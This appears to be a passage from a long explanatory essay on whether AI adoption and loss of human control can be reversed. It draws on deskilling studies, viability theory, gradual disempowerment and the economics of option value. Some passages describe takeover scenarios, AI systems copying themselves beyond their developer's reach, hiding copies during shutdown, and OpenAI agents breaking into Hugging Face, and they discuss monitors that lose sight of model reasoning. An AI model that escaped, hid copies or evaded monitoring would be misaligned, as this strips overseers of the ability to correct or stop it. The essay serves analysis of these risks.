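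The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

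The study did not assign procedures to the two periods at random, so differences between patients or seasons may explain part of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The drop was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. Chance could produce the same pattern, because an unusually good quarter tends to come before a more ordinary one.

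*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested whether doctors could go back to working without AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is quicker to confirm than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

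| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, and suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Their results for the experienced doctors are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but don't rule out a smaller one.

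Another explanation is that experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since it did not improve their results. The less experienced doctors did better while they had it. After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that almost none of that improvement remained once the AI was removed, so there was no clear sign that these doctors had lost or gained skill. Some of them performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, too few to measure a modest change.

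A software team may find it hard to go back to working without AI even if nobody's skill declines. Suppose 100 engineers can each maintain 50,000 lines of code, or five million lines together. If AI helps them build a system of 20 million lines, they will need 300 more engineers to maintain it without AI. Hiring and training that many could easily take a year.

AI developers are themselves becoming dependent on AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. A year later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude wrote most of the code at his company. Both companies sell coding tools, which gives them a reason to promote such figures, and the share of lines written by AI doesn't measure how much of the thinking people did. Still, if a developer finds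 a serious flaw in its coding model, its engineers may have to repair it without the tool they are used to, and they will be tempted to keep using the flawed model to investigate itself.

### Why going back gets more expensive

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied how electric power systems grew, argued in his essay *Technological Momentum* (1994) that society shapes a young technology more than the technology shapes society, but that the balance shifts as the technology grows into a large system. People whose skills fit nothing else, companies that have invested in the system and customers who have built their routines around it all have reasons to keep it going, and laws have been written on the assumption that it exists.

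Hughes had earlier traced this process in the German chemical industry. During the First World War, BASF expanded its high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds for explosives. When the war ended and that need disappeared, its engineers looked for other uses for the plants and their own expertise, and turned to making methanol and then petrol from coal. Coal petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and by 1933 the project's survival depended on a contract with the Nazi government.

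Momentum adds to Collingridge's account of entrenched technologies by explaining why the difficulty of reversal can grow faster than the number of users. If half of all hospitals use AI to read scans, the other half still employ doctors who can read them without it and teach others to do so. If all hospitals use it, a hospital that wants to stop has nobody to learn from. On a larger scale, the same process could gradually deprive people of influence over institutions they still nominally run.

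### Technologies that people have withdrawn

Hughes thought momentum could be stopped, and people have withdrawn many technologies after wide use. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx worldwide in September 2004, five years after its approval, because a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Adobe announced in 2017 that it would end Flash, software that much of the web had used for video and games, and did so at the end of 2020. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. Rich countries had largely stopped producing CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1996.

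These cases are good evidence that wide adoption alone does not make a technology permanent. It helped, though, that substitutes were available or on their way, and that users depended on a limited number of companies for continued supply or support. Cars need regular refuelling, so people stop burning leaded petrol soon after refineries stop making it. A model on its developer's servers is similar, because each answer requires the developer's computers. Published weights and methods do not run out, so people can keep using them without further supply from the developer.

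The list also contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how often attempts at withdrawal fail. Some of the successes were slow. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and rich countries needed nine more years to phase them out. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in about 2066, seventy years after that phase-out.

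## When the process has passed the point of reversal

Rich countries took years to phase out CFCs, but they started while the ozone layer could still recover. Some corrections start after the *point of no return*, the last moment when starting one would still prevent a permanent loss. Because corrections take time, this point often passes before anyone can see the loss.

### Why the deadline comes before the damage

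Suppose an AI agent starts corrupting a company's customer records on 1 March. The company keeps each backup for 60 days, so it deletes the last clean one on 30 April, after which the original records can't be recovered. Its staff need three weeks to check the records and find the corruption, two days to agree on a response and five days to restore the backup, which is 28 days in all. The point of no return is therefore 2 April, the last day they can start checking and still finish in time. Customers first complain on 20 May, almost seven weeks after that date, when their yearly statements arrive full of errors.

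The deadline depends on how much of the response is complete. If an engineer knows about the corruption, only the decision and the repair remain, so the company can wait until 23 April. If nobody has noticed it, the point of no return comes one full response time before the loss. It comes even earlier if damage continues after the correction, as it did with the ozone layer.

### Which situations people can still save

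The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin gave this idea a general form in his *viability theory*, which he set out in a 1991 book. Suppose that the state of a system, x, changes in a way that depends on what people do, u:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Let K be the set of acceptable states. The *viability kernel* of K contains every state from which at least one course of action keeps the system inside K indefinitely. If a state is in K but outside the kernel, everything still looks acceptable, but the system will leave K whatever people do. A process passes its point of no return when it leaves the kernel. Cano Córdoba's shields, described earlier, rely on a similar calculation for machines.

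For example, a malicious program spreads through a network, and the number of infected computers doubles every day. Essential services fail once it exceeds 10,000, so K contains every state up to that number. Technicians can clean at most 1,000 computers a day:

dx/dt = a·x − u, where a = ln 2 per day and u ≤ 1,000

The technicians can keep the infection from growing only if a·x is at most 1,000, so the kernel ends at 1,000/ln 2, or about 1,440 infected computers. With 2,000 infected computers, every service still works, but the services will fail in about four days even if the technicians clean as fast as they can.

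Delay shrinks the kernel. If the technicians need L days to get started, the infection first grows by the overshoot factor, 2^(L/D), where the doubling time D is one day. The kernel then ends at

(1,000/ln 2) / 2^(L/D)

A delay of three days lowers the largest outbreak the technicians can stop from 1,440 computers to 180. Faster cleaning can't fully make up for the delay. Even if the technicians could clean every computer at once, any outbreak above 1,250 would pass 10,000 before they began. If they started immediately, they could stop an outbreak of 1,440 while cleaning only 1,000 computers a day.

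Nobody has equations like these for AI development, so nobody can calculate where its kernel ends. But the example shows why the absence of harm so far is weak evidence that there is still time to act.

### The day of takeover is the wrong date

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to AI in 2020. People who wanted to work on AI safety were asking when AI systems might take over, to judge whether a slow plan, such as a doctorate, would produce results in time. Kokotajlo argued that they should instead consider when they would lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, which could happen years before any AI system holds political power.

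He described several ways this could happen. A developer might keep a superhuman system safely contained without knowing how to make it trustworthy. Meanwhile, competitors are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them to wait. The systems might then need years to take over, but nobody could stop them. Or weaker systems might already earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. AI-powered persuasion might also divide the public so badly that people no longer listen to warnings.

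These are hypothetical scenarios, and Kokotajlo did not show how likely any of them is. Critics also objected that a point of no return depends on who is acting and with what means. It may be too late for a few researchers to slow a profitable industry when a government still could. Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the date to be relative to a particular group and its current influence. He also allowed that influence might fade over years.

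The objection makes the idea more useful by showing that "too late" has no definite meaning until the speaker says who would act, what they would do and which loss they would prevent.

### Losing control without a decisive step

A sudden loss of control has a fairly clear date. If an AI system copies itself to computers its developer can't reach, for example, the developer can no longer switch it off from that day on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that has no such date.

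"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of the country's output has gone to workers. If AI systems do most of the work, people lose the power to strike, along with their wages and the influence those wages give them as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on politics, which makes it harder for voters to use the state to protect their position.

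Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well, for example on investments or government payments, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment is hard to notice while it happens because the economy is growing strongly and most people may be getting richer.

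This process can become irreversible even if each step in it could be reversed on its own. A firm that automates its accounts can hire accountants again, but the cost of reversing all the steps together can rise until nobody is able or willing to pay it. Suppose that returning important decisions to people would cost 1% of national income today, that the cost doubles every two years and that voters would accept at most 8%. The cost reaches that limit in year six. If reaching agreement takes two years, talks have to begin by year four, when the cost is still 4% and there seems to be time to wait.

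*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a variant in which many small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. People looking back would probably blame that event, although the point of no return could have come years earlier.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which is doubtful. If progress stalled for a decade, institutions would have time to adapt. Another doubtful assumption is that people who resist automation will eventually lose out to those who don't. That is plausible for a company in an open market, but governments have often stopped firms from competing in ways the public would not accept, as when many countries ended child labour while it was still profitable. Kulveit and colleagues would answer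 that AI companies may influence the governments that have to make such rules, which is a reason to make them before the companies become that powerful.

Their argument makes it credible that a society could pass a point of no return without noticing. They don't estimate when that would happen, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### When people could go back in principle

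Some reversals are possible but too expensive for any one company to make. Suppose a bank has replaced most of its clerks with AI, and going back would raise its costs by 5% when its profit is only 3% of its revenue. No bank will do this alone, because it would lose money while its competitors did not. Each bank has therefore passed the point of no return, but a regulator can still reverse the change by requiring every bank to go back, because they can then all raise their prices.

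Unwillingness to reverse a process can also disappear quickly. In the spring of 2020, governments shut down much of the world's economy within weeks to slow a pandemic, at a cost that would have seemed absurd a few months earlier. A process that nobody will pay to reverse is therefore less final than one that can't be reversed. But waiting for a disaster to change people's minds is a poor plan, because their new willingness can't bring back clerks who retired years ago.

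In a sudden loss of control, the hard decision about money comes before the takeover starts. Stopping a takeover in progress would be worth almost any amount of money, but by then money may no longer help. Developers can afford to act earlier, when that means interrupting a valuable test because of an ambiguous alarm. OpenAI's on-call staff advised against such an interruption in June 2026.

Other reversals may require the help of AI systems. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reports on a paper whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of several AI companies. They warn that people may lose the chance to notice problems and the know-how to fix them as they withdraw from AI research. Their example is the Hugging Face breach, which was so large that the independent researchers who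 examined it said they needed AI to do so. Dawn Song, one of the paper's authors and a vice-president for AI research at Meta, argues that monitoring AI agents already requires AI.

People can stay in control even when they need AI for a repair, just as they do when they need a machine to lift a steel beam. They keep control if they can order the repair, check the result and use another system when the first one refuses. Hugging Face's investigators switched systems after commercial models refused to help. Checking a repair is often easier than doing it. For example, an accountant can compare a restored database with known totals without understanding how the software restored it.

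In a harder case, AI systems have rewritten the software of a power grid so thoroughly that no engineer understands it. People can then ask for a repair, but they depend on the system that caused the fault to make it. They would discover this dependence at once after a sudden loss of control, but might not discover it for years after a gradual one, because people have no reason to check whether they could manage without a system that does what they ask.

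Boaz Barak, a researcher who wants people to keep control, hopes to solve this problem with AI systems that monitor other AI systems. According to thezvi, he wants well-behaved systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. A better path would require a cap on the rate of progress, which he does not know how to set.

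### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Crossing a dangerous threshold does not always cause permanent change. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, studied parts of the climate, such as ice caps and ocean currents, that may switch to a different state once warming passes a threshold. Returning to the old temperature does not reverse the switch, but some parts switch slowly. In one illustration, warming rises steadily and passes a threshold of 2°C in year 50. A fast part of the climate switches almost immediately, while a slow one switches only around year 100. For part of the time between those years, people could still prevent the slow switch by bringing the temperature down quickly enough.

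How long warming lasts can matter more than how high it gets. In a model of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, the threshold for collapse was 4°C of warming. When warming peaked 1°C above that threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, the currents collapsed, and their flow fell from 9 million to 2 million cubic metres of water per second. The currents recovered when warming peaked 2°C above the threshold but settled in 1,150 years.

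Climate researchers call the second case a safe overshoot, using "overshoot" for the height above a threshold, whereas in the arithmetic of delay it means growth during the response time. The rule for how much is safe comes from Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. Near the threshold, and in suitable units, such a system behaves roughly like

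dx/dt = p + x²

Here p is the pressure on the system, measured from the threshold. When p is negative, x can rest at −√(−p). When p is positive, there is no resting point, and x eventually runs away. Suppose that the pressure rises to a peak h and falls again, so that p = h − r·t². The borderline between recovery and runaway is the solution x = √r·t, which fits the equation if h = √r. The pressure is above the threshold for a time T = 2√(h/r), which equals 2/√h on the borderline. The system therefore recovers if

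h < 4/T²

If the pressure stays above the threshold for twice as long, the safe height falls to a quarter. To apply the rule to a real system, researchers need to know how quickly it recovers from small disturbances. Let R be the recovery time at the level where the pressure finally settles, and let χ be the peak height above the threshold divided by the distance from that final level to the threshold. The condition becomes

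χ < 16·R²/T²

A system with a recovery time of one month can spend four months above its threshold and still recover if its peak is less far above the threshold than the system normally is below it. For eight months, the peak excess must be less than a quarter of that normal distance, and for 40 months, less than 1%.

The faster a system responds, the less time it can spend above its threshold before the change becomes irreversible. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues found that ice caps and the Atlantic currents could survive centuries above their thresholds, but that the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon could do so for only decades or years. In their model, when warming peaked at 5°C and settled within 120 years, the ice cap survived but the forest was destroyed. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to settle, the forest survived but the ice cap melted.

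The rule assumes that the pressure changes slowly. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that for short crossings, the safe height is substantially smaller than the inverse-square law suggests. Random disturbances can also tip a system that never reaches its threshold. In Mongabay (2021), the scientist Steven Lade worried that readers would take the 2021 results as permission to put off climate action for a century.

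Briefly exceeding the threshold in AI development would be safe only if people knew which pressure to reduce, could bring it well below the threshold, and something pulled the system back towards its earlier state. Lost skill may meet these conditions. A hospital that relies too heavily on AI for six months still employs doctors who remember how to work without it, and they can regain their skill through practice. Published weights do not meet them, because nothing pulls the copies back. Intrusions also fit them poorly, since they can develop within hours.

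Unlike an ocean current, an AI system that pursues a goal might resist attempts to reverse the process, and so might companies that profit from exceeding the threshold. Nobody has measured a threshold or a recovery time for AI development, so the formula can't give a safe limit. It does give people who think they have already gone too far a reason to turn back quickly, because halving the time above a threshold allows an overshoot four times as high.

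### Is the point past, near or far?

Sam Altman opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon," a reference to the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. The essay was optimistic. Altman meant that the rapid development of superintelligence had begun, not that people had lost control, and he listed making it safe as a task still ahead.

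In November 2026 Altman described control as something people still have. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he wrote that the requirement to keep it "should ultimately constrain AI progress". In an interview covered by TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, he warned that people might give up control, deliberately or by accident, and be unable to regain it. These statements are compatible with the essay if rapid development can begin well before the point of no return.

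Others think little time is left. After METR's autumn report on Anthropic, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, although the companies could still choose to stop. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) think AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

Hinton and others are less definite in their paper. They think limited hardware, the difficulty of automating all of AI research or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but are less sure how much this will speed up capabilities or create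 severe risks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in dangerous settings to take decades, so they would presumably put any point of no return much later.

These forecasts concern different events, such as automated research, an attempted takeover and widespread adoption, and the point of no return could come before any of them. That point also depends on how long the correction takes. If a permanent loss could happen in 12 months and a legislature needs 18 months to pass and enforce a law, a new law would come too late to prevent that loss, but a developer that can shut down its models in ten days still has most of the year to act.

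### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People could also pass the point of no return on purpose, by giving AI systems irrevocable authority. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, Axios reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees believe humanity may eventually need to do this for certain decisions. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, also citing Axios, says these employees are associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and think that people both will and should hand over authority safely. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, publicly rejected the idea, as Altman had done earlier that month.

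Amodei called the claim that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his statement, in which he compared government by AI with autocracy. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency even if the promise were true.

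The evidence about Anthropic's employees is weak because Axios relied on unnamed sources and Anthropic's competitors benefit from the accusation. Amodei's public record supports him. The blogger thezvi looked for contrary statements, and the closest was a slide from a 2023 company presentation that Amodei did not give.

Amodei distinguished between AI that performs tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and AI that governs people. He would limit some automation of tasks too. Anthropic does not expect that Claude could safely build one leading model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding. Amodei also dismissed some of his competitors' talk of human agency as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they sell much the same automation as Anthropic.

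The distinction between tasks and government is clear in law but may not last in practice. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a parliament could keep all its formal powers and still come to depend on AI systems for its revenue, its advice and the enforcement of its laws, without anyone having decided to hand over control. At a New York Times conference, Altman called even a gradual handover a terrible idea, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето*. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he added that preventing one means dealing with competitive pressure and accidental transfers of control.

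The executives therefore agree in public that people should not deliberately hand over control, and the unsolved problem is how to avoid doing it by accident. In *AI #197*, thezvi argues that opposing a handover is not a plan, and that once superintelligence exists, every known alternative to a handover looks even worse. He proposes not building superintelligence. A more limited safeguard would be to delegate each decision to AI for a fixed term, such as one year, after which authority returns to people unless they renew the delegation. This would work only if people could still make the decision themselves when the term ended.

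### Signs that could come early enough

People can measure some of the things that determine the point of no return, such as how long they need to shut AI systems down, even though they can't observe the point directly. A company could measure its shutdown time by ordering staff, without warning, to stop every copy of a model and recording when the last one stops. OpenAI's real shutdown in July 2026 took ten days to reach the last known copy, which is too slow for any loss that could become permanent within a week of the alarm.

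Successful drills are weaker evidence than they appear. After ten successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Drills with a cooperative model also can't show how long it would take to stop one that hides copies of itself.

Another measure is the share of AI research that AI systems carry out. According to InfoCom, Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. The share can be a misleading guide to speed. If AI does a fraction s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes faster by a factor of

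1/(1 − s)

If AI did 26% of research work and took no time to do it, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. It would be 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes with the last few per cent, so a government that waits for research to become obviously faster may have little time left. The real factors would be lower, because AI's work takes time and people still have to check it.

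Hinton and colleagues want companies to report this share along with the pace of progress, how they divide research spending, and their use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. The use of AI in those decisions may be the most informative, because a company could automate most of its programming and still have people decide what to train and when to stop. Fist and colleagues want governments to specify in advance the level at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks.

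Companies' own figures need outside checks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. But according to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's autumn report partly by arguing that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster.

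The point of no return also depends on whether people can still see what a model is doing. Researchers now read the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Business Today, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down. Companies could test their monitors by planting faults and tracking how many the monitors catch. If that share fell, problems would take longer to detect and the point of no return would come earlier, even if the models behaved no worse.

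The most direct test of dependence is to switch the AI off. A hospital or software company could work without it for a day each month and measure how long the staff need to get back to normal. The climate research offers a reason to track that time, because systems with a tipping point recover more slowly as they approach it. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber estimate the recovery time from repeated measurements as roughly

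Δt/(1 − a)

where Δt is the interval between measurements and a is the correlation of each measurement with the previous one. If a company counts its unresolved faults every week and the correlation is 0.8, the recovery time is about five weeks. If the correlation rises to 0.95, it is about 20 weeks. Nobody has shown that this warning works for organisations that depend on AI, and it would be of little use against a sudden loss of control, which could happen between two measurements.

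## The value and cost of waiting when a step cannot be undone

People who fear that a launch could be irreversible can postpone it until they know more. If the technology is safe, postponing it delays its benefits. Economists worked out in the 1970s how to compare the loss from delay with the value of what people might learn.

### Option value in two periods

Suppose a developer can launch an AI system now, launch it one period later or never launch it. If the system is safe, it earns 1 in each period of use. If it is harmful, the launch causes a total loss of 15. The developer thinks the system is safe with probability 0.9. Launching now is then worth

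0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.3

Never launching is worth zero, so a developer who considers only these two choices will launch. But suppose that tests during the first period would show whether the system is harmful. A developer who waits for the results will launch only a safe system, and earn 1 from it in the second period. Waiting is therefore worth

0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The developer who waits gives up expected first-period earnings of 0.9 and avoids an expected loss of 1.5, so waiting is better by 0.6.

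*Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in a 1974 paper about developing wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. They showed that people who decide by averages alone are too quick to take irreversible steps, even if they have the averages right and don't mind risk. The developer who launches for an expected 0.3 makes this mistake by overlooking the chance to decide later with better information.

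The value of waiting depends on what people learn while they wait. If the tests catch a harmful system with probability q, waiting and then launching only a system that passes is worth 1.5q − 0.6, which is better than launching now only if q is above 0.6. People who call for a delay should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn from it.

Reversibility also changes the answer. If the developer can withdraw a harmful system after one period and limit the loss to 1, launching now is worth

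0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7

This is nearly twice the value of waiting, but it depends on the developer discovering the harm within the reversal window. If the developer discovers it too late, the loss is 15 again. Launching now still beats waiting if the chance of discovering the harm in time is above 43%.

### When only a launch can teach

Now suppose that tests reveal nothing and people learn about the harm only by using the system. A developer who waits one period learns nothing. An irreversible launch in the second period would lose 0.6 on average, so the developer would never launch and waiting is worth zero.

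| How people learn | Can they withdraw the launch? | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | No | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Tests | Yes, at a loss of 1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Only by launching | No | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only by launching | Yes, at a loss of 1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Waiting is better than launching immediately only when tests are informative and the launch is irreversible. If the developer can learn only by launching, it should launch at once, even if what it learns comes too late to use, because waiting doesn't improve the odds of a good outcome.

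A small trial is often better than either choice. Suppose the developer gives the system to 10% of users in the first period, which reveals the truth and produces a tenth of the earnings or the harm. Even if nobody can undo the trial, it is worth

0.9 × (0.1 + 1) − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.84

That is almost as good as waiting for a perfect test. It also eases the Collingridge dilemma, because people learn about the technology before they depend on it. But the calculation assumes that a tenth of the users can do only a tenth of the harm. If the trial gives users the model's weights and one user publishes them, the full loss of 15 may follow, and the trial is then worth −0.51.

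### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People learn about most technologies both by using them and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, an AI company decides how far to scale up a technology, by deploying it more widely or developing it further. The technology is either good or bad for society, and its scale can never fall.

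Greater scale and more time both bring new information, but either may be useless without the other. For example, some side effects appear only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. A company knows at least as much as its regulator, but it captures an outsized share of the gains or suffers less from the harm than society does. The regulator can tax, reward or forbid any path the company might take, but it doesn't know what the company has learned or how far the company's interests differ from society's.

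Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which works as follows:

1. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology in this period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.
2. It makes that scale the cap for the period.
3. The company can choose any scale up to the cap, without tax or reward, but can't exceed it.
4. In the next period, the regulator uses what it has learned to decide how far to raise the cap. If the news is bad, it leaves the cap where it is.

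They prove in their first theorem that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however far its interests diverge within the model's limits. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by choosing the pace itself, because the company might know nothing the regulator doesn't.

The harder part of the proof shows that the cap never gives society less than this on average. If the company scales up to the cap, society gets the pace the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short, it has a reason to be cautious, and society has a stronger one. For example, suppose that the company and society both gain 1 from further expansion if the technology is good, but if it is bad, society loses 15 and the company only 3. The company will hold back when it thinks the chance of harm is above 25%. Society would want it to hold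 back above about 6%, so society benefits whenever the company holds back.

The guarantee is limited, however. If the company privately estimates a 15% chance of harm and the regulator has no reason to worry, the company will expand, and the cap will not stop it.

The second theorem shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee without ever giving the regulator a reason to replace it. Any other policy with the same guarantee must set the same cap and can't penalise a company on balance for reaching it. Such a policy could still pay the company to scale up, but a company that privately learned of a danger might then keep scaling to collect the payment, so the regulator would later want to abolish the payment. A company that expects the rules to change can also time its expansion to influence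 the new ones.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems leave open how fast development should go, where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. In their model, the regulator can measure scale, prevent every violation and revise the cap as soon as it learns something. A real regulator that needs three periods to respond would let the technology keep growing for that long after the first bad news. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out rivals at home and in countries with no cap.

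The assumption that scale never falls fits published weights better than a model on its developer's servers. If people can easily reverse an expansion, they have less to gain from limiting it, as the two-period example shows. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where people can make a bad technology safe, for instance through safety research. Waiting then gives people time to repair the technology as well as learn about it, and an adjusted cap is still the best policy.

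They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful AI has not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling it up. They published this version in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Why economists disagree about early adoption

Other economists have reached opposite conclusions about AI adoption, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that adoption may be irreversible. For example, schools may be unable to give up language models even if the models clearly harm learning.

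Under these assumptions, according to the summary of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. The two-period example shows how this can happen. Suppose productivity doubles before the second period, and the harm doubles with it to 30. Launching now is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3, while waiting for the test is worth 1.8. Growth increases the loss that people avoid by waiting, but not the first-period earnings they give up.

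Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different result by assuming that people may have to use AI to learn about its harms. He compares "learning by doing", where the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of potential users who have adopted AI, with "lab learning", where researchers discover the harm without any adoption. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best rate of early adoption, relative to no learning. Optimists expect the benefits to exceed the harms, and pessimists expect the reverse.

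| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

In the reversible case with learning by doing, full adoption is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

Here b is the benefit per period, d the damage, μ the chance of harm and δ the weight given to the second period. If d is three times b and δ is 0.9, the expression is positive, and adoption is worthwhile, for any μ below 49%. Without learning, μ would have to be below 33%. (The January 2024 draft states a higher limit because of a sign error.) People can accept an expected loss in the first period because they will stop if adoption causes harm and continue if it doesn't.

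To see the irreversible case, apply Gans's learning rule to the earlier example. If a share x of users get the system in the first period, the developer discovers any harm with probability x and then stops expanding. The launch is worth

−0.6 + 2.4x − 1.5x²

The expected value is highest when the developer launches to 80% of users (x = 0.8), where it is 0.36, compared with 0.3 for launching to everyone. The best launch holds back only a fifth of users and gains little, because the developer also learns less from a smaller launch. If the chance of harm is 12% instead of 10%, launching to everyone loses 0.04 on average, so a developer who couldn't learn from a launch would never launch. With learning, a launch to about 74% of users is worth 0.08.

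Gans notes that laboratories can miss effects that appear only when many people change their behaviour. For example, AI might demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, then help them by offering new, personalised ways to learn. A short study that caught only the early harm could keep a useful tool out of schools. In a 2024 article in Business and Finance, Gans proposed more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage.

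Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider who should decide on such experiments. In their model, developers are more optimistic than society and bear little of the harm to others. Making developers pay for the damage they cause doesn't solve this. If society sees a 10% chance of a loss of 15, it expects to lose 1.5. A developer who sees a 2% chance expects to pay only 0.3, and will launch anything that earns more than that. A regulator could tax optimistic developers more to correct for this, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

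Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-step process. The regulator first either permits a release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it approves or withdraws the system. Without a regulator, developers would sometimes run tests too, but with more users than is best for society. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of a limited release.

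They represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which makes a test worthless. This goes too far because the result of a small trial can still prevent a large launch, even if nobody can undo the trial itself. That is why the trial on 10% of users was worth 0.84.

Whether to release a model early or wait depends on the harm. Developers are likely to discover flattery or bad advice through use, and they can replace a faulty model on their own servers within days, so early use makes sense. They can test in an isolated environment whether a model is able to attack computers, and publishing its weights is irreversible, so it makes sense to wait for the test results before publishing them.

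### Learning by releasing

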